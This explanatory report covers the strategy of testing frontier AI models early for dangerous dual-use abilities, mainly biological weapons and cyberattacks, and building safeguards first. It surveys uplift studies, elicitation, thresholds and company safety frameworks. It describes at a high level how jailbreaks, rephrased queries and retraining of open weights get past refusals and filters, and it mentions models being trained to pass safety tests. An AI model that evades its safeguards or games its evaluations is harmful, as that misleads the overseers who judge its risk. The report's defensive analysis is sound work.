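# Finding easily misused AI capabilities early and building safeguards before stronger models arrive

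## What the strategy is and the terms it uses

General-purpose AI models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini learn a wide range of skills in training, including some that their developers did not aim for or foresee. Many of these skills are dual-use, meaning they can be used to help or to harm. For example, a model that can explain to a biology student why an experiment failed could, if it is good enough, do the same for someone trying to make a weapon.

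In this strategy, developers and outside testers look for early signs of a dangerous ability in today's models, then build protections against its misuse before a stronger model arrives. The strategy concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, because new abilities tend to appear in them first. The main harm it aims to prevent is help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, especially biological ones.

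Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes, gave an early statement of the idea in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). Before a large training run, a developer already has weaker models to study, including earlier models and experimental ones built while preparing the new one. It can test these, try to forecast what the planned model will be able to do, and delay the run or train a smaller model if the forecast is bad enough. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) turned this into a promise that if a model has capability X, the developer will have protections Y in place or will delay. Part of the appeal is political, because people who expect dangerous AI very soon and people who expect it never can both agree to such a promise. If the capability never appears, the promise requires little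 beyond testing.

### The four steps

The strategy involves choosing a harm and a threat model, which is a description of who might cause the harm, by what route, and which obstacle AI could remove for them. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, the government's AI testing body, recommends that developers write threat models before training starts. Each one should list, in order, the tasks that lead to the harm and show where an AI model could help.

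The danger of a capability depends heavily on who uses it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, compares an actor's money, skills and equipment to a ladder with some rungs already in place. AI adds rungs, and the danger depends on whether the actor can then climb high enough to cause harm. A state weapons programme already employs experts, unlike a lone amateur. Most of the worry about biology concerns someone closer to the amateur, with basic scientific training, who could use a model in place of an expert adviser they could never hire.

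Testers measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with other resources, usually the internet alone. If 14 of 20 beginners bake a good loaf with a chatbot's help, and 11 of 20 do so with only a search engine, the uplift is three more successes per 20 people. Comparing against the internet keeps testers from counting information as dangerous when a model merely repeats it from a public website.

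**Testing current models for early signs.** A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model has an ability that could enable serious harm. In the ideal version Karnofsky imagines, testers would give determined, reasonably talented people with no expertise some basic equipment and an AI model, tell them to produce a weapon, and see whether they succeed more often than a group without the model. Nobody can run that test, so testers use a proxy task, which is a safer task that stands in for the harmful one.

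Proxy tasks vary widely in how closely they resemble the real task. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body, describes the range. The fastest approach takes days and compares a new model's scores with those of an older model that the developer already judged safe. A slower one, which can take a couple of weeks, tests the model for a particular skill that experts think bad actors need but lack. It may include red teaming, in which experts play the part of an adversary. In the most realistic approach, people work through a simulation of a large part of the scenario, some with the model and some without it. The Forum doubts that this is feasible for every model.

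Most tests are cheap to run and can only show that a model is below the level of concern, which testers call ruling out. For example, answering exam questions about biology is much easier than guiding a novice through months of laboratory work, so a model that does badly on the exam probably could not guide the novice. But a good exam result is very little evidence that the model could, and its developer can then be unable to show either that it is safe or that it is dangerous.

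Testers also cannot rule out a capability if they have not brought out the model's best performance, an effort called elicitation. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, had been in use for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly improved its performance. Anyone who had ruled out a capability before then had tested a weaker system than the one people later had. The Frontier Model Forum therefore suggests leaving room for better techniques, or treating a test result as valid for a limited time.

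In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) object that this strategy relies too much on assumptions. Testers assume that they have thought of the relevant threats, that the proxy task tracks the real one, and that their elicitation was good enough. In many cases, nobody can currently justify these assumptions. Barnett and Thiergart want regulation to require developers to state and defend them. The objection looks strongest against forecasts because, as Shevlane and colleagues conceded, some abilities emerge only at greater scale, so a weaker model may show no early sign of them.

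A **capability threshold** is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said stronger safeguards are needed. Parents set a similar threshold when they decide to lock the medicine cabinet once their child can climb onto a chair. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, found capability thresholds in every company policy it studied. Setting the level beforehand makes it harder to explain away an awkward result later.

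Karnofsky recommends that developers add safeguards when tests suggest that a model is near the threshold, without waiting until it has clearly crossed it. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) uses "yellow lines" for early-warning indicators and "red lines" for intolerable thresholds.

**Under this strategy, developers build safeguards before a model has the dangerous capability.** A safeguard is any measure that makes a model harder to misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests. They add classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that screen requests or answers and block or reroute the risky ones. They also check who is asking, and they guard the model's weights, the trained parameters needed to run a copy. In Karnofsky's worked example, a determined user must reliably fail to get weapons advice, and a terrorist group must be highly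 unlikely to obtain the weights. By that standard, a developer that cannot ensure both should not release such a model, or even store it.

Safeguards are hard to design for dual-use capabilities because a broad block on biology, for example, would also shut out vaccine researchers. One response is to block as narrow a range of material as possible. Another is trusted access, which gives vetted users a model with fewer restrictions than the public version.

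### What a model can do and what users can get from it

When a chatbot refuses a tester's dangerous question, either the model lacks the knowledge to answer or it has the knowledge and its safeguards are working. An ordinary user cannot tell which is true and does not need to, but a developer needs to know in order to decide what to build over the next year.

Users can sometimes get around a model's refusals with a jailbreak, an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. Anyone who obtains the model's weights, meaning its trained parameters, can also train the refusals away. This doesn't require theft if the model is open-weight, because anyone can download and alter its weights. If testers had measured only the public version, with its refusals in place, they would have missed abilities that even people with modest resources could reach.

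The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* separates two kinds of test. Maximal capability evaluations try to measure the upper limit of what a model can do before the developer adds safeguards, to find out which safeguards it needs. Safeguard evaluations then test whether those safeguards work once they are in place. For the capability tests, some developers keep a "low-refusal" version of the model, which they give to trusted testers, including some outside the company, but not to the public. The Forum sensibly recommends that testers consider a specific adversary, such as someone who has stolen the weights but lacks the computing power to do much retraining, rather than assume one with unlimited resources.

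A high score from a low-refusal model does not show that the public can get the same help, since the public product may refuse to give it. Even when the product refuses, the underlying model may still be capable of giving that help.

### The two lead times

Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (March 2025) shows the strategy working roughly as intended. The company, which develops Claude, reported that its models were showing "early warning" signs of rapid progress in biology and cybersecurity. Within a year, Claude had gone from scoring below leading experts to scoring comfortably above them on a test of laboratory troubleshooting in virology. In a small planning exercise, novices did somewhat better with the model than without it, but even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. Anthropic concluded that its models were still below its threshold but getting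 closer, and it spent more on having safeguards ready in time.

Whether the safeguards are ready in time depends first on how long the developer has until its own next model. In a made-up example, testers see early signs of a dangerous ability in January. The stronger model that may cross the threshold is due in July, but the safeguards will not be finished until October. To close this gap, either testers would have to see the signs three months earlier, or the developer would have to delay the release by three months.

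Both options have drawbacks. An earlier warning has to come from a weaker model, which shows fainter signs of the capability, so it is more likely to be a false alarm. Waiting costs money and may let competitors get ahead, which is why Shevlane and colleagues advised developers not to make firm promises about release dates. Developers can ease this tradeoff with a more limited release, which the U.S. AI Safety Institute suggests considering, or by installing safeguards before tests have shown a need for them, as some do.

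The example also simplifies the dates. Protection of the weights has to be ready before the classifiers, because a model can be stolen before its public release. The nine months are also a guess. Karnofsky called reliable refusal of harmful requests an open problem, with no guarantee of a solution within any particular period. Developers can plan and hire towards a date, and Anthropic now publishes a roadmap of goals for its security and safeguards, but they cannot be sure that the research will succeed in time.

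The other lead time lasts until other people can run an equally capable model. It matters because a developer's classifiers protect only that developer's product. Once someone else releases an open-weight model with the same ability, a bad actor can use that model instead. The cost of reaching any fixed level of ability falls quickly after a frontier model first reaches it. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance in a frontier model and its wide availability the "adaptation buffer", and argues for using it to make society harder to attack.

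A developer can delay its own model but has far less control over when others release theirs. In the example above, a three-month delay would close the gap in the developer's own safeguards, but it would not stop a rival from releasing an equally capable model in August without safeguards.

### Why biology came first and cyber second

Biology is a slightly odd main case, because the models are generalists and there are many other threats, yet every frontier developer's safety framework mentions biological risk. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that someone might be sceptical of this priority and gives two reasons for it. First, a successful biological attack could be unusually severe, since a virus can spread far beyond its first target. Second, some of the material obstacles that used to protect the public have shrunk, because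 synthetic DNA has become cheaper and standard kits and laboratory equipment are easier to get. If materials hold fewer people back, more of the remaining obstacle is know-how, which a language model might supply.

The first reason is sound, but it would be a reason to worry about biology even without AI. The argument therefore needs the second reason, and Anthropic itself raises the hard question of how information on a screen translates to an actual laboratory. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning difficult to put into words, like knowing by eye when a reaction is ready. Anthropic writes that it would be less worried if this barrier stopped every novice. It also calls its trials, in which people wrote plans with and without Claude, imperfect proxies for the real world.

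Some evidence still supports scepticism about the biological danger. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and found that AI gives uplift mainly on digital tasks, while tacit knowledge and physical work remain substantial barriers. Anthropic itself classes the danger as a low-probability, high-impact risk. But the strategy can apply before the danger arrives, provided the harm would be bad enough, and the safeguards slow enough to build, that waiting for proof would be a mistake. Biology fits that description better than most other areas.

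Cyberattacks became the second case, and the laboratory objection doesn't apply to them because a model can act directly on computers. Developers also train models heavily on code, and code is easy to check, so the skill improves fast. CSIS gives these as the reasons the threat has become real sooner in cyber than in biology, where physical materials and experiments still slow things down. The early signs were clear by March 2025, when Anthropic's models had gone in less than a year from solving under a quarter of a set of hacking exercises for high-school students to solving nearly all of them.

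Dual use is also more immediate in cybersecurity, because attackers and the owners who want to repair a flaw use the same skill to find it. CSIS therefore argues that models with this skill should not be restricted too tightly, and that defenders should be able to use them before attackers do.

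## The first warnings, 2019 to 2023

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, though it usually took a few tries to get a good one and the model sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed the misuses OpenAI feared, which were automated impersonation and the automated production of misleading news articles, abusive posts and spam. The list did not include weapons. OpenAI released only a much smaller version of the model and withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code.

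OpenAI called this an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some researchers could rebuild the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give everyone else time to discuss what such systems would mean. By May it had settled on a staged release, putting out larger versions one at a time and studying the effects of each. It released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November.

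Many academics thought this was overblown. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among language researchers, who saw nothing special in the model and suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity. In MIT Technology Review, Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had staged the release of a similar model, applauded the intent but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

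The delay did allow some useful research. For example, OpenAI built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text. But OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, published that August, had estimated that a working detector would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate. OpenAI released the full model anyway, before its detector met that standard.

By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model, it had less reason to hold it back. More than five groups had told OpenAI that they had replicated GPT-2, and others had released larger models. OpenAI also reported in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that readers found the full model's text only slightly more credible than that of the next size down (6.91 against 6.72 out of 10). Outside researchers had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

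That could mean the delay worked, or that GPT-2 was never much use to spammers. The second explanation seems more likely, because smaller versions had been public for months and OpenAI had found no misuse of those either.

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) notes that some people still recommended staged release four years after the argument about GPT-2, and gives an example of how it can fail. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, only through a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but someone leaked them after 12 days.

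### From fake text to weapons

A 2022 paper by Fabio Urbina and colleagues brought weapons into the discussion. The organisers of a Swiss arms-control conference had asked a small drug-discovery company, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, to talk about how others could misuse its technology. The company had never considered this before, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022). Its staff made software that normally avoids toxic molecules search for them instead. Within hours it had generated 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent.

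Nobody made any of the molecules, and predicting that a molecule is toxic is far from producing a weapon. In *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) agreed that almost anyone in the field could repeat the exercise. But the software could not reliably predict whether a molecule was practical to manufacture, and toxicity is only one of the properties a weapon needs. Von Csefalvay also doubted that anyone who wanted chemical weapons needed new ones. The exercise shows that experts can work with a dual-use tool for decades without noticing how it could be misused. It shows little about what an amateur could do, because professionals ran the software.

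Chatbots raised the question of whether AI could help amateurs misuse biology. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) treats chatbots separately from specialist design software because a chatbot can combine many sources, explain them to a beginner and point out things the beginner did not know to ask about. It was still unclear whether the chatbots of the time taught dual-use topics any better than a search engine.

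*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reported a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that tested whether chatbots would help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Students and instructors without a scientific background formed three groups of three or four, and each group had an hour with several chatbots, including GPT-4. All three groups obtained relevant information, most of which the chatbots gave freely.

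Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible as soon as scientists credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. That claim was too strong to rest on a one-hour classroom exercise in which nobody did any laboratory work. There was no comparison group without chatbots, and the students could also use search engines, so nobody could tell how much the chatbots had added. The organisers kept no detailed records and based the paper on what the groups reported at the end. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics beforehand, which probably helped them ask better questions.

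Soice and colleagues acknowledged most of these limits and conceded that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through the whole process. The exercise is better evidence about safeguards. Developers had trained some of these chatbots to withhold dangerous information, but that training barely hindered three groups of amateurs. Soice and colleagues wanted outside experts to test new models before release. They also wanted developers to remove the most dangerous publications from training data, which they estimated would exclude under 1% of the papers in PubMed, the main index of biomedical research.

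Researchers have since made the missing comparison for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models substantially raised novices' scores, often to expert level.

### The case for testing

A developer could not use a classroom exercise to decide whether to release a model. Shevlane and colleagues had argued in May 2023 for more systematic testing. Developers already tested their models for bias, truthfulness and offensive language, but very few tests covered harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Regulators of medicines and airliners need ways to assess a product's risks, and AI regulators would too.

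Shevlane and colleagues listed nine kinds of dangerous ability to look for, including cyberattack, manipulation and help with acquiring weapons. They suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or that it acted against its developer's intentions. Testers therefore don't have to guess how many malicious users there are, but a model can count as dangerous even if hardly anyone would want to misuse it.

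Some of this testing had already begun. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had outside experts check whether it could help people develop CBRN weapons.

Deciding what to publish was hard. Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to report their results to outsiders, who could then check whether a release was justified. But they warned that a striking result might encourage a weapons programme, and that a competitor who learned it was behind might neglect safety to catch up. Publishing detailed tests carries a further risk, because developers could train their models to pass them, much as Volkswagen cheated on emissions tests. Two months later, Anthropic faced the same conflict between the benefits and risks of publishing.

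### Anthropic's red teaming of biology

Over six months in 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, testing how far its model could help someone misuse biology. It outlined the work that July in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023).

Anthropic and the experts started with threat models that defined which information was dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers would have to be. Accuracy and frequency matter because an attacker often has to string together many correct pieces of information.

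Suppose a project needs ten correct answers and a model gets each one right 80% of the time. It will get all ten right only about 11% of the time. If its accuracy on each answer improves to 95%, that rises to about 60%. So a model can look only slightly better on individual questions and still be far more useful for a long project.

The experts then questioned the model through a secure interface, without the monitoring and enforcement tools that covered the public version. They learned how to get the best answers from it, including by jailbreaking it. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests so that it could repeat the process on later models without another 150 hours of experts' time.

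The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. This happened often in some of the areas Anthropic studied, but not in most. There were also signs that larger models were more capable in biology, and Anthropic expected that giving models tools would make them more capable still.

Anthropic judged from this that a model without safeguards could help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone, and do some tasks the attacker otherwise could not. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but growing fairly fast, and worried that the danger could become real in two to three years, "rather than five or more".

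The strategy depends on early warnings like this one, and the link with model size is the most important part of the warning. Rare expert-level answers matter mainly if larger models are better, because they then show what to expect from the next model.

The comparison with the internet has weaker support. Anthropic had not yet measured how much faster people could work with a model than with a search engine, and listed this as an experiment it wanted to run. Until then it relied on the judgement of experts, who know what an attacker would need but cannot easily predict how well a novice would cope with the model's answers.

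Anthropic also tried two safeguards. The first was a set of training changes that helped the model tell harmful uses of biology from harmless ones. These drew on constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model to follow a written set of principles. Anthropic called the changes straightforward and reported that they meaningfully reduced harmful outputs.

The second safeguard was a set of classifier-based filters, which made it harder to collect the many expert-level pieces an attacker would need. Even a mediocre filter can help, because a long project gives it many chances to block an answer. In the invented example, a filter that stopped each dangerous answer half the time would let all ten through about once in a thousand attempts. The true protection would be much weaker, because a real attacker could rephrase a question and try again.

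Anthropic had both safeguards running in its public model by the time it published the work, so it had acted early on the small risk it found in 2023. But it suspected that bad actors could adapt openly available models once those models were capable enough.

### What Anthropic kept secret

Anthropic called the details of its findings highly sensitive and published only its general conclusions. It did not disclose in which areas of biology the model had often given expert-level answers, how the model scored on the new tests, how many experts took part, or how much the safeguards had reduced harmful answers. It briefed government officials and other developers privately.

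Anthropic had a clear reason to keep the areas secret, since attackers could use a list of them to learn where a chatbot was most useful. It had much less reason to withhold the number of experts or the effect of the safeguards. Without such figures, outsiders had to trust a company's account of its own product. Sceptics who accused OpenAI of hype over GPT-2 could at least download the smaller versions and judge for themselves.

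Anthropic responded by calling for new, impartial evaluators who could handle sensitive information securely. That would help if the evaluators were free to disagree with the company in public. A year later, Fortune's *Anthropic calls for AI red teaming to be standardized* (2024) described a wider, ongoing debate over whether disclosing a model's weaknesses helps researchers or adversaries more.

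### The White House and the Senate

Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary commitments to the US government on 21 July 2023, within a week of Anthropic publishing its findings. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to red teaming by their own staff and independent experts before major releases, with significant attention to whether a model makes it easier to develop or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons. The companies also promised to protect unreleased model weights and publish their safety evaluations, although they could leave out dangerous capabilities that it would be irresponsible to disclose.

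The commitments applied only to models more powerful than any then available. This suited a strategy of preparing for stronger models, but it left out GPT-4 and Claude 2, which people were already using.

Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a Senate subcommittee the same warning in stronger terms. He wrote in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) that current systems could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a biological weapon, but "incompletely and unreliably". He said a "straightforward extrapolation" suggested a substantial risk that systems would fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards.

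Amodei estimated that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, that chip speed doubled every one to two years, and that algorithms became twice as efficient every year. Multiplied together, these rates give growth of between 32-fold over two years and 8,000-fold over three. That is good evidence that models would improve a great deal, but extrapolating to when they would become good enough at biology to guide an attacker also requires knowing how skill in biology grows with these inputs.

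The forecast is also awkward to check because it assumed that nobody would add safeguards, so the absence of an attack would not prove it wrong. Testers can check whether a model without safeguards could supply the missing steps by some point between July 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards as a precaution in 2025, before it had a firm answer.

Amodei asked Congress to go further than the White House had and require every new model to pass safety tests before release. Amodei acknowledged that such standards might slow AI development substantially, and that this might be necessary. Amodei also testified that the science of testing was in its infancy, which made it hard to say what a law should require. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, welcomed the companies' promises but called them "unspecific and unenforceable", according to the Senate Judiciary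 Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024). Congress did not pass the law Amodei wanted, and that September Anthropic set rules for itself in its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Blumenthal's criticism has held up well. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the 16 companies that eventually signed, using what each had made public by the end of 2024. The average score was 52% overall and 17% on protecting model weights, where 11 companies scored zero.

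These scores are a little harsh, because some of the companies mostly do not develop models, and a company may have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights. But the White House had created no way to monitor the commitments, so the public could not tell a company that kept its precautions secret from one that had taken none.

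## Company frameworks and how they scope the tests, 2023 to 2026

In July 2023 seven companies promised the White House that they would test their models for weapons risks, but they did not say what they would do if a model proved dangerous. Four developers later put this in writing. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and Meta its Frontier AI Framework in early 2025. All four contain rules of the kind Karnofsky described, which require specific safeguards if a model has a specific capability. METR has since found twelve companies with published safety policies.

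### The first versions

Anthropic's first policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs, each with its own list of controls. Anthropic promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards. It also set numerical guidelines for its testing, including how much computing power testers should use for elicitation and how large a safety margin they should leave.

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a beta, OpenAI (2023) scored models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and autonomy. It used the scores to limit both release and further development, and would release a model only if it scored medium or lower after accounting for safeguards. OpenAI also formed a Preparedness team and a Safety Advisory Group to oversee the work.

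Google DeepMind (2024) defined "critical capability levels" in autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. Meta started with the catastrophes it wanted to prevent, such as biological weapons spreading to people with little skill, and then considered whether a model would make any of them possible.

### The versions now in force

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. For each threshold, Anthropic now lists two sets of measures. The first is its own plan, which it expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The second is what it thinks the whole industry should do, which it says it cannot commit to alone.

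Anthropic also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must describe the risk that remains after safeguards and explain why the benefits justify it. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report. Outside review is required only if a model can largely automate AI research and the public version omits important information. However, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can request a review at any time.

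Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dates from 15 April 2025, and OpenAI was still applying it in September 2026. It covers three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two thresholds for each, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold could make an existing danger significantly worse, so OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model at the Critical threshold could create a new kind of danger, so OpenAI must also have safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject.

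Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, keeps the critical levels and adds "tracked" levels below some of them, for harm that would be significant but not severe. When a model reaches a critical level, staff must write a safety case, an argument reviewers can check that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must approve the safety case before a public release. A tracked level calls for a risk assessment but no safety case.

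Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaced its earlier framework on 8 April 2026. It still starts from catastrophic outcomes, and it adds loss of control to the existing risk areas of cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta said it would test models before and after adding safeguards, whether or not it planned to release the weights. It also promised to report publicly on its results, its reasons for releasing a model and the limitations it had not yet fixed.

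### Choosing the harm and the actor

To apply these rules, a company has to decide how much harm counts. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The harm must also be plausible, measurable, newly possible because of frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons out of its main categories partly because it cannot study them fully without classified information. Google DeepMind keeps chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear weapons in one category and does not set a numerical threshold for "severe".

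The companies agree much more closely on whose misuse to guard against. Each has a threshold for models that could help people with limited skills or resources make a weapon that already exists. Anthropic and OpenAI have a second threshold for models that could help skilled people make a new one.

| | Anthropic: known weapons | OpenAI: High | Anthropic: novel weapons | OpenAI: Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
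| Who gets the help | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | A well-funded team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | An expert, or no one at all if the model does the work through connected equipment |
| What the model makes possible | Making or obtaining, and using, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists | A highly dangerous new threat, or fully automated production of a new or regulated biological one |
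| Baseline in the wording | None | Tools available in 2021 | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | None |
| What the company will do | Keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards | Have strong safeguards before release and strong security during development | Extend ASL-3-strength protections to more uses and advise policymakers | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |

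The two lower thresholds are so similar that a model that crossed one would probably cross the other. The upper two differ more. A model that could run a laboratory and produce a known, regulated biological agent without human help would reach OpenAI's Critical threshold, but Anthropic's wording would place it under known weapons because the agent is not new.

The planned responses differ even more. OpenAI says it will stop development at the upper threshold. Anthropic plans to continue development with wider protections. It recommends much more for the industry, including security at roughly level four on a five-level scale from the think tank RAND. Anthropic says it expects to meet these recommendations for known weapons, but doesn't say this for novel ones.

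The baseline a model is compared with can decide the result. A new model might help novices much more than a 2021 search engine would, but no more than last year's chatbots. It could cross OpenAI's High threshold, which uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline, but it would not cross a threshold that used last year's chatbots. Google DeepMind also uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI. A fixed baseline seems better because, with one that is updated, a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous ability without any single model crossing the threshold.

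### Choosing the tests, the effort and the margin

OpenAI uses two kinds of test. "Scalable evaluations" are automated, and OpenAI sets beforehand the score that suggests a model may have reached a threshold. In biology they cover five stages of a weapons project, from the first idea to release, and include troubleshooting laboratory work. "Deep dives" check those results with slower methods such as expert red teaming or laboratory studies. OpenAI makes the final decision by weighing all the evidence, so a high automated score is not enough by itself to conclude that a model has reached the threshold.

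The next step is elicitation, which means drawing out the most a model can do. OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. If it plans to release the weights, it may also retrain the model as an attacker could. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what people will later get from the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy set this effort at 1% of compute. Anthropic now has a general aim of matching the effort a likely adversary would make, which is more sensible but harder for an outsider to check.

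Testers also need a buffer, because the next model may be much stronger. Anthropic's first policy measured this buffer in effective compute, which combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both multiplies effective compute by nine. Anthropic tested at every fourfold increase and left a sixfold buffer.

To see why those numbers fit together, suppose a danger would appear at 60 units of effective compute. A sixfold buffer puts the warning at 10 units. A model at 9 units passes, and the next test, at 36, triggers the warning well before 60. In practice, nobody knows how much compute it would take for the danger to appear. Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer in October 2024, conceding that the science was not mature enough to determine how large it should be.

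Google DeepMind sets "alert thresholds" somewhat below each critical level to catch a model that might reach that level before the next full assessment. If a model reaches an alert threshold but staff judge that it is still far from the critical level, they may move the threshold. This is reasonable if the threshold was set too low, but it means the company can change its own threshold after a model has reached it.

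A margin can also come from how a company treats uncertainty. OpenAI says in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document on its legal duties, that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. This is probably the most useful margin, because the developer bears the burden of a poor test.

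Finally, companies decide when to test again. Anthropic used to repeat its full assessment after three months of improvements to a model. It changed the interval to six months after finding that teams were spending their time running tests instead of making them better. Under its current policy, it produces regular Risk Reports and an extra analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. OpenAI runs its automated tests before every release its framework covers, including some changes to existing models.

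Google DeepMind does a full assessment before the first outside release of a new frontier model. For later versions, staff first look at things like size and general benchmark scores, and repeat the full assessment only if the model has improved enough to undermine their earlier reasoning. This saves effort, but it could miss a model that has improved at biology but barely on general benchmarks.

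### A published example: Meta's Code World Model

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), by its MSL Preparedness Team and AI Security Team, illustrates these choices. Meta wanted to release the weights of Code World Model, a fairly small model, with 32 billion parameters, for writing and reasoning about code. The report is dated 11 May 2026 but applies Meta's earlier framework.

Meta tested for two kinds of harm, cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. In biology, it considered two scenarios: medium-impact weapons spreading to people with low or moderate skill, and high-impact weapons spreading to highly skilled people. The proxy tasks covered experimental design and knowledge, including practical laboratory knowledge. Some were public and some private, and the most sensitive private ones concerned harmful agents or safer substitutes for them.

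Meta then ran the same tests on three capable open-weight models: Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-Coder and gpt-oss-120b. Given ten attempts at each of 40 hacking exercises, Code World Model solved 10 and the others solved between 7 and 11. None of the four fully broke into any of ten practice machines. Meta reported that its model consistently performed at or below the level of the others in biology. Meta rated the risk "moderate" and released the weights.

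The elicitation was careful in some ways. Meta tried several sets of instructions, reported the best result, and gave the models plenty of room to reason. But it gave them only two basic software tools in the hacking tests. It also did not retrain the model to remove refusals or sharpen harmful skills, because it assumed a malicious user who was not an expert in developing language models.

That assumption is weak for an open-weight model, because one expert can retrain it and pass the result to non-experts. OpenAI's framework mentions retraining for this case. Meta acknowledged the gap and said it intended to explore such tests.

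The comparison with other open models is good evidence that this release added little to what anyone could already download, but it cannot show that those models are safe. The standard also becomes easier to meet each time another company releases a stronger open model.

### Two outside proposals

The company frameworks mostly concern general-purpose models. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2025) instead covers models trained on biological data. It draws on biologists' decades of experience deciding which research is too risky to treat as routine. It recommends prioritizing the capabilities that could lead to very large-scale harm, above all outbreaks that could grow into pandemics, and testing for them before release.

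This would leave most biological models alone, which is an advantage in a field where nearly every tool has some conceivable misuse. It would also cover specialised models that company frameworks may miss. Google DeepMind, for example, defines a frontier model partly by its generality, so a powerful but specialised biology model could fall outside its framework.

The second proposal, Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), is about how hard the tests should be. Karnofsky calls an ability that should trigger new safeguards a tripwire. He suggests pairing each tripwire with a "limit eval", the hardest test that a developer could in principle run and base a decision on. For weapons, this test might check whether a model can guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making a weapon.

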